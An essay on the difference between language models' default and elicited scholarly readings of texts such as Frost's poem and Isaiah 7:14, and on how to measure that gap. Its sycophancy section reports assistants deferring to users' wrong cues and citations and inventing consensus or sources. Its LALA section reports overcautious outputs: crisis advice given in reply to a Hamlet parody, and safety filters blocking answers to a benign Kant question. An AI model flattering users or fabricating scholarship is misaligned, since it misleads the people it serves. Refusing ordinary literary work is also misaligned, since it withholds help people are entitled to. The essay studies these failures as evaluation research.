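# The gap between a language model's default answer about a text and the scholarly reading it can give when asked

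## Popular readings, scholarly readings and default answers

General readers and specialists understand many famous texts differently, including Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" (1915). Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn from text that contains both kinds of reading. When someone asks a model what the poem means, it may give the popular reading, but it may give a different one if asked for the critics' view. A reader who asks only the first question may not suspect that the model could have given another answer.

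The speaker of Frost's poem chooses between two roads in a wood and ends by claiming that he took "the one less traveled by" and that this "has made all the difference". Most readers believe him and read the poem as a tribute to people who go their own way. Robinson (2016), in *Robert Frost*, a guide for the Poetry Foundation, recalls the scene in *Dead Poets Society* where Robin Williams, as the teacher, quotes these lines to pupils who have just fallen into step with one another. Orr (2015), in *The Most Misread Poem in America*, reports that when the poet laureate Robert Pinsky asked Americans for their favourite poem, Frost's was the clear favourite among more than eighteen thousand entries, and that in mid-2012 people searched for it on Google at least four times as often as for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*.

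Critics who reject the popular reading point to the middle of the poem. The speaker first says that the road he chose "wanted wear", but then says that earlier walkers had worn the two roads "really about the same" and that both "equally lay" under fresh leaves that morning. In the last stanza, he predicts that he "shall be telling this with a sigh" ages from now, and the story he expects to tell, that he took the less travelled road, contradicts the one he has just told. On this reading, as Orr puts it, the poem is a commentary on the self-deception people practise when they construct the story of their own lives.

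Frank Lentricchia goes further in a passage from *Modernist Quartet* (1995) on the website Modern American Poetry. He argues that the last stanza foreshadows the popular reading, the happy version that a later audience will want to hear. Many people miss the point, he says, because Frost puts the admission that the roads were alike in a subordinate clause. Frost also writes in a familiar genre, the landscape poem with a moral at the end, so readers wait for the moral and remember it.

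Frost's letters support the critics up to a point. He sent the poem as a tease to his friend the poet Edward Thomas, who tended to regret whichever path they took on their walks, but Thomas took it seriously. An excerpt from Orr's book in Literary Hub traces the correspondence through six steps, including Frost's explanation that the sigh was "a mock sigh" and Thomas's reply that he doubted whether anyone would see the fun without being shown. The popular reading is hardly a sign of stupidity, since Thomas was a gifted poet and missed a joke about himself.

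Critics agree less on what should replace the popular reading. Lentricchia draws a bleak lesson, that the choices which shape a life are irrational and that "we are fundamentally out of control". Mark Richardson, in *The Ordeal of Robert Frost* (1997), which Modern American Poetry also excerpts, accepts that the roads are alike but rejects this lesson. He argues that choices people make carelessly still turn out to be decisive, and that people may rightly claim in retrospect the purposes that drove them. He wants to defend the poem against being read as a platitude or as merely a joke about Thomas. Orr, in the Literary Hub excerpt, calls the usual interpretation "almost certainly wrong" but says the parody reading isn't quite right either, because a poet who only wanted to mock would have made the two roads lead to the same place, which Frost never does.

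The correction has also become popular, which complicates using the poem as a test. In The Paris Review's *Is Robert Frost Even a Good Poet?* (2025), Jessica Laser introduces the Frost biographer Adam Plunkett and remarks that people love to point out that the roads are worn about the same. Plunkett himself thinks the reader's wrong first impression "is part of the point". A reviewer of his biography in The American Conservative complains that he overcomplicates a straightforward poem. So a model that answers "the roads were the same and Frost was joking" gives an answer that is common among educated readers and that Richardson and Orr both consider too simple.

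### Isaiah 7:14

Isaiah 7:14, a verse of the Hebrew Bible, raises a difficulty that Frost's poem does not, because a religious tradition teaches the popular reading. Many Christians know the verse from the Gospel of Matthew as the prophecy that a virgin will conceive and bear a son, Jesus.

Historical scholars read Isaiah's Emmanuel prophecy in its original setting. In 735 BC the kings of Aram (Syria) and of the northern kingdom of Israel attacked Jerusalem. The prophet Isaiah offered Ahaz, king of Judah, a sign: a young woman would bear a son and name him Emmanuel, "with us is God", and before the boy was old enough to choose good over evil, the land of the two hostile kings would lie deserted. The Hebrew word for the woman is *'almah*, which means a young woman of marriageable age "without specific reference to virginity", according to the editors' notes in *Isaiah*, a translation published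 by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). The ancient Greek translation, the Septuagint, has *parthenos*, which normally does mean a virgin, and Matthew relied on the Greek. The USCCB editors read the sign as reassurance for Ahaz during the crisis. They note that another promise in the chapter, set sixty-five years ahead, would have been too distant to reassure him, and they suspect it was added later. The commentary in *The Virgin and the Syro-Ephraimitic War*, from Southern Methodist University (SMU), states more bluntly that the ancient text "says in fact nothing of a virgin birth at all".

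The Catholic Church nevertheless holds that the verse is about Christ. Its Catechism, in the section the Vatican publishes as *Conceived by the Power of the Holy Spirit*, presents the virginal conception of Jesus as the fulfilment of Isaiah's promise. In a 1996 address reproduced in EWTN's *Isaiah's Prophecy Fulfilled in Incarnation*, Pope John Paul II granted that *almah* simply means "a young woman", but he saw the guidance of the Holy Spirit in the Greek translation. An older Catholic note on the Vatican website says that the prophet "need not have known the full force latent in his own words". Someone can hold both the historical reading and the Church's, because the first concerns what Isaiah and Ahaz could have understood and the second concerns what the verse means within the whole of the Church's scripture.

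Protestant fundamentalists burned copies of the Revised Standard Version on church lawns after its translators chose "young woman" over "virgin" in 1952, according to Burke's *Did Isaiah really predict the Virgin birth?*, a report for Religion News Service. Burke adds that the objection to "virgin" dates back at least to a second-century Christian dialogue, in which a Jewish speaker raises it. Direct prediction still matters to evangelicals, and *Evangelicalism and Old Testament Messianic Prophecy* (2025) describes prophecy about Jesus in the Hebrew Bible as a major part of their apologetics. Of the English translations on the website BibleGateway, 38 had "virgin" and 16 had "young woman", according to GetReligion's *Want to see scholars fight?* (2020). This count doesn't measure the share of readers who hold each view, but it gives some idea of how often each wording appears in a model's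 training data.

### Three types of question

When a model can give a scholarly reading on request, people may say that "the model knows better" than its default answer. That phrase means different things for three types of question.

A *settled error* is a mistake that anyone can check and that specialists do not argue about. The typical case is a false attribution, such as crediting a line to a writer who never wrote it. A similar mistake is calling Frost's poem "The Road Less Traveled", which Orr notes people routinely do, and he has caught an accomplished critic doing it. For Isaiah 7:14, an example would be the claim that the Hebrew verse contains *betulah*, when the word is *'almah*. *Does Isaiah 7:14 Refer to a Virgin Birth?*, by a Jewish author at Aish, identifies *betulah* as the specific term for a virgin. "The model knows better" has its plainest sense with settled errors, because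 the model can produce a fact that its default answer contradicts.

A *majority view* is a reading that most specialists share and that differs from the popular one. Two examples are that the two roads were equally worn and that *'almah* does not by itself mean a virgin. For such readings, "the model knows better" can only mean that the model can report what most specialists think and why. The specialists could be mistaken. Peter Gentry, writing for the Text & Canon Institute, reports that the linguist Christophe Rico has recently challenged the consensus on *'almah* with a study of the word's semantics. One dissenter does not stop a view from being the majority's, but there is no agreed number of dissenters that would, and sorting questions in this way takes judgement.

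Readers of Isaiah can also depart from the majority view for reasons other than ignorance. A believer who says that Isaiah 7:14 foretells the birth of Christ may have made no mistake about the Hebrew. He is answering a question about scripture, while the historian is answering one about the eighth century BC. A user who asks a model "What does Isaiah 7:14 mean?" could be asking either question.

In a *live dispute*, specialists disagree. One example is what Frost's irony amounts to, as Lentricchia and Richardson show. Another is the identity of Isaiah's young woman and her child. Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* lists three major proposals. One is that she was Ahaz's wife and the child was the future king Hezekiah, but Jerome objected around AD 400 that Hezekiah had already been born. Others identify the child as the son whose birth Isaiah reports in the next chapter. Pope Benedict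 XVI, whom Burke quotes, found nothing in the verse's own historical setting that corresponds to it. On questions like these, there is no agreed scholarly reading for a model to give, so it can only report that the dispute exists, who holds which view, and why. Presenting Lentricchia's conclusion as "the scholarly reading" would mislead readers, even though it would sound more learned than the popular reading heard in graduation speeches.

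The types classify questions about a text, so one text can raise several types. With Frost's poem, there is a settled error about its title, a majority view on the state of the roads, and a live dispute over what follows from the roads being alike. A single answer to "What is this poem about?" may involve all three.

### Terms

A *default answer* is what a model gives to a plain question, such as "What does 'The Road Not Taken' mean?", with no role, request for scholarship or other special instructions. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the default answer can vary from one attempt to the next, and it makes sense to ask how often it includes the scholarly reading.

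An *elicited answer* is what the same model gives to the same question once the prompt adds something that might change the reading. The mildest addition is an *explicit request*, which asks what specialists hold without naming their view. A prompt that names their view ("Aren't the two roads equally worn?") supplies the answer, so the model's agreement is much weaker evidence that it knows the scholarly reading. *The gap* is the difference between how often elicited and default answers give the scholarly reading. Suppose that, under a given scoring rule, a model gives the equal-roads reading in 30 of 100 default answers and in 90 of 100 answers to an explicit request. The gap is then 60 percentage points. A gap of zero can mean either that the model always gives the scholarly reading or that it never does, however one asks.

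A *base model* is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. It will tend to continue the opening of a school essay on Frost as a school essay, and the opening of a journal article as a journal article. It therefore has no default answer in quite the sense that an assistant does.

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a certain manner. Developers typically use example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. Post-training can influence which of several available readings the model gives first, and in what tone.

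A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A company's chat application normally has one, so the answer a member of the public sees there may differ from the default answer a researcher gets from the same model without a system prompt.

A *persona* is a role that a prompt assigns to the model. An *expert persona* tells the model to answer as a specialist, for example "you are a professor of Hebrew Bible". Unlike an explicit request, a persona describes a speaker without asking for anyone's view, and the model produces what such a speaker would say. It could give a professor's reading of *'almah* or only use a professor's vocabulary.

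The gap raises two questions. The first is what it shows about the model. The scholarly reading may be *latent knowledge*, information that the model stores but that its ordinary answers do not show. Or the request may only prompt the model to imitate academic prose, which happens to produce the right reading for a poem that critics have written about so often but would fail on a more obscure one. The second question is whether developers or users can change the default so that a plain question brings the scholarly reading, or at least a mention of it. Nobody would object to such a change for the title of Frost's poem, but for Isaiah 7:14, whoever makes the change also decides whether to treat a plain question about the verse as a historian's or a believer's.

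## How the gap is measured

How informative a measured gap is depends on how much of the answer the prompt reveals. The prompts below for one question reveal progressively more, from a plain question to a prompt that contains the scholarly reading.

| Rung | Example | What the prompt gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain question | What does "The Road Not Taken" mean? | Only the title |
| 2. Scholarly vocabulary | How does the speaker's retrospection work in "The Road Not Taken"? | An academic register, and perhaps a hint about where to look |
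| 3. Expert persona | You are a professor of American poetry. What does "The Road Not Taken" mean? | Who is supposed to be answering |
| 4. Explicit request | What do specialists hold that "The Road Not Taken" means? | That the user wants the specialists' view |
| 5. Question about a dispute | Do specialists dispute the usual reading of "The Road Not Taken"? | That a rival reading may exist |
| 6. Reading supplied | Some critics say the two roads were equally worn and the speaker will misreport this. Are they right? | The scholarly reading itself |

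Scholarly vocabulary is the hardest part of a prompt to control, because technical words carry content. "Retrospection" hints that the speaker's later account deserves attention, and a question about Isaiah's "oracle from the Syro-Ephraimite war" supplies the historical setting the scholarly reading depends on. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tried to change only the register of legal questions. It rewrote expertly worded scenarios in calm and then in distressed everyday language, and kept the rest of each prompt and the scoring fixed. The effect varied with the area of law and among the three frontier models tested, and at its smallest it was almost zero, so scholarly wording does not necessarily improve an answer. It might sometimes help by changing the task a model infers, an effect reported in earlier research that *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews. For example, the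 word "retrospection" may lead a model to answer as if for a seminar, when it would have treated the plain question as homework.

When the prompt explicitly requests the scholarly reading, a correct answer counts as recall because the model has to produce it unaided. Asking whether critics dispute the text tests both recall and recognition. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, because critics dispute something about nearly every famous poem, but a model that goes on to describe the rival reading has recalled it. When the prompt supplies the reading, the model only has to recognise it, and the test needs false readings as well as the true one to distinguish recognition from agreement. Models can favour an answer in the prompt even when nobody endorses it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that models leaned towards whichever answer the prompt had included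 as an example of the required format.

### Testing knowledge separately from its use

*To Know or Not To Know* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ambiguous names, tested whether models could describe two readings of a name before testing which one they used. It covered six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3, and 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. The researchers asked each model about "fruit Apple" and "company Apple", and kept only the names for which every model could describe both. To see which reading each model used, they asked it to group lists of names by what the names had in common, without saying what that was.

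They then asked questions that make sense for only one reading, such as "Provide the founding year of Apple", with and without the hint "company". They scored whether the model chose the right reading, not whether the date was correct. Models chose correctly 85.3% of the time on average. When the right reading was not the one a model preferred, the average was 74.5% without the hint and 85.1% with it. Models still made some errors with the hint. For example, when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation.

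The hint therefore raised the less favoured reading by 10.6 percentage points, but it raised the preferred reading by 13.6, from 85.4% to 99.0%. Much of its benefit may have come from making the question clearer, whichever reading was right, rather than from bringing out a neglected reading.

In the last step, the researchers turned each model's own answers into yes-or-no questions and put them back to it. None of the six confirmed everything it had said. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901 and then gave that as his date of birth. Recognition is usually easier than recall, but a model can evidently fail at it and still have the information. (Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activations, which has difficulties of its own.)

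These percentages come from two-year-old models and from tests on names, which do not need interpreting the way Isaiah does. The order of the tests still applies to texts. If a researcher first establishes that a model can explain both readings of a poem, then a default answer that contains only one is probably not due to an inability to explain the other.

### The formula and control questions

In symbols, with *D* for default answers and *E* for elicited ones:

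D = P(scholarly | question)

E = P(scholarly | question, prompt)

gap = E − D

The vertical bar means "given", and "prompt" stands for whatever the researcher adds to the plain question. Each rung above the first has its own *E*, so a model has several gaps, and anyone reporting "the gap" should name the prompt used. Researchers who ask each question several times should average the results for each question first, then average across questions, so that questions with more attempts don't count more.

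Suppose a researcher collects 100 questions on which specialists disagree with the popular reading. The model gives the scholarly reading for 30 by default and for 80 when explicitly asked for it, so the gap is 50 percentage points. But asking what specialists think also suggests that they disagree with the popular reading, and a model might say they do even when they don't.

So the researcher adds 100 *control questions*, on which specialists share the popular reading. One might ask whether George Orwell's *Animal Farm* is about Soviet communism. On these, suppose the model claims a scholarly departure 5 times by default and 20 times after the same request. That rise of 15 points is a measure of what the request does where there is nothing to find, and subtracting it leaves a net gap:

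(80 − 30) − (20 − 5) = 35 points

The subtraction is a rough correction. It assumes that the request produces as many spurious departures on the test questions as on the controls, and that on the test questions these count as correct. Often they wouldn't, since a model inventing a departure from the popular reading of Frost could easily invent the wrong one, and then 35 is too low. It could also be too high if the controls are so straightforward that even a model prone to inventing departures gives the usual reading. Choosing controls of similar age, fame and difficulty helps, and so does publishing all four counts.

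A hundred questions is also a small sample. If we treat the four percentages as independent, the 95% margin of error on the net gap is about 15 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50. Asking the same questions under both prompts usually narrows this somewhat, because each question is then compared with itself.

### Small changes of format

Control questions do not help if the model is reacting to details of wording that have nothing to do with scholarship. The clearest evidence that models do this comes from law. American judges often read a statute or contract by its "ordinary meaning", the sense ordinary speakers would give it, and at least one federal judge has asked chatbots for that meaning. Because the court wants the popular reading, missing expertise cannot explain an answer that changes with the wording of the question.

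Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this use of models on 138 short insurance disputes in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper accepted for the 2026 FAccT computing conference. In one dispute, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", an accident damages his GPS system, and the question is whether ordinary speakers would take "accessory" to include the GPS. An earlier team had put the disputes to more than 1,300 American speakers of English. Purushothama and colleagues put them to GPT-4 and 14 openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters.

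The researchers gave each model each dispute in nine formats. Some were questions about whether the policy covered the claim, ending in "yes or no" or "no or yes", or about whether it did *not* cover the claim. Others had the model agree or disagree with a statement that the claim was or wasn't covered, or choose between two options presented in either order. The researchers converted every response to "covered" or "not covered", using the probabilities the model assigned to its first word. A model with a settled view of the dispute would give the same verdict in all nine formats.

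At least one format reversed the verdict in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing "do you agree that he is covered?" with "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the version tuned to follow instructions.

Giving the same verdict in all nine formats is a severe test. One format required the model to say whether it disagreed that the claim was not covered, which the researchers acknowledge is hard for people too. But even without the four formats that caused most of the trouble, models still gave the same verdict in all of the remaining five on only 33% of items. GPT-4 did best, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine formats for 68 of the 138 disputes.

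On the simplest yes-or-no format, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the 138 disputes, apparently regardless of the facts. These models would have rated highly on stability alone, so the study also compared verdicts with people's. The best match was GPT-4 on the yes-or-no format, whose probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". With a cut-off fitted to the human data, it predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time. It was still badly wrong on some disputes. When a cracked bathtub leaked a sculptor's paint through her floor, GPT-4 strongly favoured cover under a clause about escaping water, but only 17% of people did.

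A 46-point shift from a change of format is nearly as large as the 50-point gap in the hypothetical example. So a researcher who compares only one plain wording with one scholarly wording can't tell whether the model responded to the request for scholarship or to an incidental difference in phrasing.

Newer models may give more consistent answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it used its reasoning mode, though its verdicts still diverged from people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which favours the legal use of models, reports similar results across model families, settings and prompt variations. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to 25 hard questions about what is reasonable tended to align with people's, although they varied less. However, *Too Fast, Too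 Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning and found that they labelled under 70% of 196,000 cases correctly and were heavily influenced by logically irrelevant features. The older figures probably exaggerate the problem for current models, but researchers would still have to check each model before relying on a single wording of a prompt.

Repeating one prompt many times is not a sufficient check. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models a table of genes and asked for a ranked list of twenty, using two prompts that meant almost the same thing. Each prompt could produce highly stable lists across runs, yet for some models the two prompts' lists had very few genes in common. Some of this disagreement may have been legitimate, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares sensitivity to trivial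 changes with a familiar fault in psychological testing, where two supposedly equivalent forms of a test give different results.

The obvious remedy is to write several versions of both the plain question and the request, and compare the averages. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) used up to ten rewordings of each of 236 expert-written questions about language and literature, and averaged the scores for each question. Fourteen questions had no acceptable rewording, which may often be the case for literary questions about a precise phrase. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) also reverses its questions, so that a model is asked which of two things is smaller as well as which is larger. On the ladder, the equivalent would be to ask whether specialists dispute the usual reading of Frost's poem and, separately, whether they accept it. If a model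 says yes to both, its answers give no information about what specialists think.

### Choosing the best prompt

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why trying many prompts and reporting only the best score biases the result. Even if several prompts are equally good, their scores on a limited set of questions will differ by chance, so the highest score is partly due to luck.

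Suppose 20 prompts would each bring out the scholarly reading 60% of the time in the long run. If their chance errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 69% on average on a set of 100 questions. In practice the prompts tend to get the same questions wrong, so the excess would usually be smaller, but all of it is added to *E* and therefore to the gap. The guide's solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

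A single prompt can also mislead when nobody selected it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared published scores for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks, with the same models' scores over many prompts. Some published scores were near the top of the range and others near the bottom. When measuring the gap, the likely error is an overestimate, because a researcher who hopes to find hidden knowledge will refine the scholarly request and leave the plain question as first written. This makes *E* too high and *D* possibly too low.

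### Agreement with the user and invented scholarship

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to match what the user seems to believe, even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can look like knowledge when the user's hint happens to be right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

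In one experiment, the researchers picked 15 famous poems and checked that every assistant could name the poet. They then wrote 300 prompts that credited a poem to a different famous poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, and one analysed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. This comes close to a gap for a settled error, because the assistants could name the right poet and didn't. But the prompts gave them the wrong name, so the experiment shows the effect of a misleading cue, not how the assistants would have answered a plain question.

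More recent systems still defer to supplied authority. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models legal questions with misleading citations and scored them on an index where a lower figure means more deference to those citations. Llama-3.1 scored 46.9% and the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B scored 13.4%. The paper suggests that models trained to reason at length may be more likely to justify what a prompt gives them than to question it. This is a hypothesis, but it raises concern about any test that gives a model a scholarly reading with a critic's name attached and counts how often the model agrees.

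Cues can also favour the popular reading. "I love how this poem celebrates going your own way" is not a plain question, so the answer to it shouldn't count towards *D*. At the top of the ladder, a researcher can present the scholarly reading, the popular one and a false one with equal confidence, each in a separate conversation. If the model endorses all three, endorsing the scholarly reading is no evidence that it knows that reading.

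A question can also contain a false premise about the text. Foster and colleagues include one that quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. According to the expert's reference answer, Othello has no suspicions yet, and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. A model that accepts the premise has to make up an interpretation to fit it.

A model asked what specialists hold may also invent a consensus, cite a nonexistent article, or credit a real critic with a view the critic rejects. Control questions detect invented departures from a shared reading, but they don't detect when a model gives the correct reading of Frost and attributes it to a book that does not exist. That reading still counts towards *E*, but the scorer should check the reference and record the invention separately, because it misleads a user who wants to look up the critics.

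### Scoring an answer that contains both readings

Default answers often contain more than one reading. A model might spend four paragraphs on Frost's "The Road Not Taken" as a celebration of independence and add in the fifth that some critics find it ironic. Whether this counts as giving the scholarly reading depends on the scoring rule, so the choice of rule can change the measured gap considerably.

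In another hypothetical set of 100 default answers, 10 open with the scholarly reading, 20 reach it later and adopt it, 30 mention it without adopting it, and 40 leave it out. After an explicit request, the numbers are 70, 10, 10 and 10. If only an opening statement counts, *D* is 10, *E* is 70 and the gap is 60 points. If the answer must adopt the reading somewhere, the gap is 50. If any mention counts, it is 30. The right rule depends on what is being studied. The strictest suits a study of what a hurried reader will take away, and the loosest suits a study of whether the model raises the alternative at all. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the answers, or report all the categories.

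An answer can also mention an idea without explaining it. Foster and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 against one written by the expert who set the question, judging its coverage of the expert's points, its accuracy and its relevance. When assessors break down a partly correct answer skill by skill, they give no credit for the word "irony" unless the answer explains the ironic meaning. Where a text supports two readings, full marks may require both. For example, one question is what a speaker means by replying "Drop the lore man" to somebody with a long story to tell, and the expert expects the answer to say that it could mean either "tell me" or "spare me". Answers about a poem whose meaning is still disputed should be marked the same way. The rubric does not cover where in an answer a point appears, so anyone using it to study default answers would have to record the position as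 well.

Because reading thousands of answers takes time, researchers increasingly have another model score them. In the LALA study, human experts and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the 17 tested models almost identically, but they scored different sets of answers, so the similar rankings do not show how often they would agree on the same answer. For measuring the gap, agreement matters most when an answer gives a scholarly reading in its last paragraph. Researchers could check it by having people and the judging model score the same sample of such answers.

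## Evidence from literary and historical texts

Nobody seems to have measured the gap directly for literary or historical texts by asking the same models the same questions with and without an explicit request for a scholarly reading. The fullest evidence so far comes from the LALA benchmark of October 2026, in which experts marked models' interpretations, but it did not include a second version of each question that asked for a scholarly reading.

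Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote LALA's 236 questions. Foster and colleagues put every question to 17 models, with no worked examples and no hint of the expert's answer, and six of the question writers marked the answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. Answers could earn half marks, so these percentages are not the share of questions answered correctly.

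Across all 17 models, scores averaged 35.1% on literary analysis and 25.4% on questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, compared with 45.3% on logic. Excluding two base models that scored almost nothing would raise the literary average to 40% at most. The three proprietary models did better than that. When the markers graded each skill separately, these three earned full credit on 52.5% of the skills in questions about texts, compared with 27.4% for the openly available assistants. The proprietary models still did better on logic, where they reached 73.3%.

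Sol also scored a second set of answers, this time to reworded questions, separately for relevance and for coverage of the expert's points. On literary analysis, the answers averaged 83.7% for relevance but only 27.6% for coverage.

Foster and colleagues trace these omissions to a recurring error, in which models offer a familiar interpretation without checking it against the wording. They miss a change of tense or an alteration to a famous passage, or they settle on one meaning where the text allows two. The familiar interpretation is not always a popular one. DeepSeek R1 took the ambiguous reply "Drop the lore man" as impatient, while Gemini took it as a friendly invitation. Each settled on a single meaning, even though this exchange has no popular reading.

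Another question used a version of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot, and the models had to explain what the change of style did to it. All 17 models scored zero. Sol treated the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. Sol failed to recognise a parody, which is a different problem from repeating the popular reading of *Hamlet*.

### The Othello question

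LALA's question about the "Excellent wretch" speech comes closer to a popular reading, because the one thing most people know about Othello is his jealousy. The question wrongly assumes that he already suspects Desdemona, when the speech is tender. The 17 models together earned 10 of the 34 available marks, so at least seven scored nothing.

A model could fail this question in several ways. It might accept whatever the user asserts. Like a casual reader, it might think of Othello as the jealous husband and interpret every speech accordingly. Or it might not know where the speech comes in the play, or what "wretch" could mean in 1604. All of these failures receive the same score, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a low mark may reflect missing knowledge, misinterpretation or both.

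A second Othello question also has a false premise. Models are asked to demonstrate how the meaning of "honest" in the play "is resolved into unambiguous praise of the tragic hero", but the characters use the word above all of Iago, who is deceiving them. Hardly anyone believes this premise, so a model that accepts it is following the prompt and not a popular reading. The models averaged 29.4% on this question, exactly what they scored on "Excellent wretch". Two questions are weak evidence, and the experts may have expected more from one answer than from the other. Still, the matching scores suggest that accepting a false premise could account for much of the failure on the first question, without any preference for the popular Othello.

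Follow-up questions could separate the explanations, provided each went to the model in a new conversation:

- "What does Othello mean by 'Excellent wretch'?" removes the false premise. A model that now explains the tenderness was probably misled by the user. One that still brings up his suspicions has either preferred the popular picture or doesn't know any better.
- "When in the play does Othello say this, and what does he suspect by then?" tests the first fact the model needed. "What could 'wretch' mean as a form of address in Shakespeare's time?" tests the second. A model that gets both right had the information and failed to use it.
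- "How do Shakespeare scholars read this speech?" is the explicit request. Over many such questions, the difference between the answers to this and to the first follow-up would be the gap.

The third follow-up could also bring out a point the expert's answer leaves out. Iago hints about Cassio earlier in the scene, and the line about chaos coming again makes an audience uneasy about what will happen when Othello stops loving Desdemona. A marker comparing default and elicited answers would have to distinguish the defensible claim that the speech anticipates his jealousy from the claim that it *expresses* his jealousy, which gets the order of events wrong.

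Scores on single questions also vary a lot with the wording and the marker. When Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the "Excellent wretch" question, the average fell from 29.4% to 8.5%. On "Drop the lore man" it rose from 11.8% to 43.5%. For another question, the expert inserted the anachronism "genome" into a passage of Kant to test whether models would notice it. One automatic rewording added a question about Kant's concept of a natural purpose, which steered models away from the altered word. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on every reworded version of that question because safety filters blocked its answers, so those scores don't measure how well it reads Kant.

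### Base models and assistants

The base models' very low scores on LALA may exaggerate the gap between their answers and their underlying knowledge. DeepSeek V3 Base earned 2.7% of the marks, while DeepSeek V3, the assistant built from it, earned 40.5%. Ministral 3, a much smaller model, earned 2.5% in its base version and 34.9% when tuned to follow instructions. The two Ministral versions are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training is central to making linguistic knowledge usable, though they think it adds skills piecemeal rather than producing a general ability to interpret.

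However, the base models had shorter output limits than the assistants, and the prompt formats varied. Ministral's base version returned 22 blank answers. More fundamentally, a base model may continue a bare exam question with another exam question, which would score zero even if the model had learned a great deal of Shakespeare criticism. A better test of its knowledge might be to give it the opening of a scholarly note on the speech and see how it continues. Foster and colleagues cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that models could recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they could answer explicit questions about them.

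Two explanations fit the jump from 2.7% to 40.5%. Post-training may have taught DeepSeek V3 some interpretation, or it may mostly have taught the model to respond to a question with an answer, in which case the base model already contained most of the information. Deciding between these explanations would require testing a base model with several kinds of opening, but LALA includes only two base models, each tested with one kind.

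### Choosing a reading from a list

A model that recognises a good interpretation it would not have offered has at least some of the relevant knowledge. The largest test of such recognition for literature is *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,331 multiple-choice questions on close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage's language produces its meaning. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues built it from 49 student essays written for exams in an introductory literature course. They discarded essays graded below 80%, used models to turn the rest into questions and write the wrong options, and had the course instructor check that clearly weaker alternatives to each right answer were possible. The right answers therefore reflect what good first-year students wrote, which is quite different from the interpretations specialists defend in print.

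The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, where guessing would get about 25%. Most scored above 90% at finding where in a passage a stylistic feature occurred. Choosing the historical, cultural or biographical context that mattered to the passage was harder, and the best model, o1-preview, scored 67.6%. This second skill is nearer to what the historical reading of Isaiah 7:14 requires.

Sui and colleagues report that models scored below experienced human readers on 10 of the 11 tasks, but the comparison favors the humans because it matches the best person on each task against the best model. Only three people took part, and each answered a small sample of the questions. The participants' weighted average was 65.6%, below the top model's score, and on one task two of the three got every question wrong. The models tested were from the GPT-4o and o1 generation, so the scores are a poor guide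 to current systems.

The scores measure whether models recognise a reading, not whether they can recall one. Sui and colleagues planned an open-ended version in which models write their own close readings. Giving the same models the same questions in both formats would show how often they recognise a reading they don't volunteer. Adding a third condition that explicitly asks for the scholarly reading would measure the gap between what models say by default and what they can say when asked.

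### Prompts that change the account

A few studies have given a model the same material under different prompts, but they did not measure whether the scholarly reading appears. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5-mini rate 100 short stories for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. The model saw only the text in one condition and only the title and author in the other. In an earlier version of the framework, also called *SAGE* (2026), the title-only prompt told the model to draw on academic analyses and cite critics where relevant, which is a kind of explicit request for a scholarly reading.

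The average ratings in the two conditions differed by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. Ratings are too coarse to show whether asking for the critics' view changes the model's interpretation, since a model could call Kafka's story profound in both conditions and give it opposite meanings. Language models wrote twenty of the stories, and no critic has written about those twenty, yet the model rated them about the same on average from their titles alone as from their texts. Wang and Zhou take this as evidence that the ratings don't depend on remembered reputation, but that leaves unexplained what the title-only ratings did depend on.

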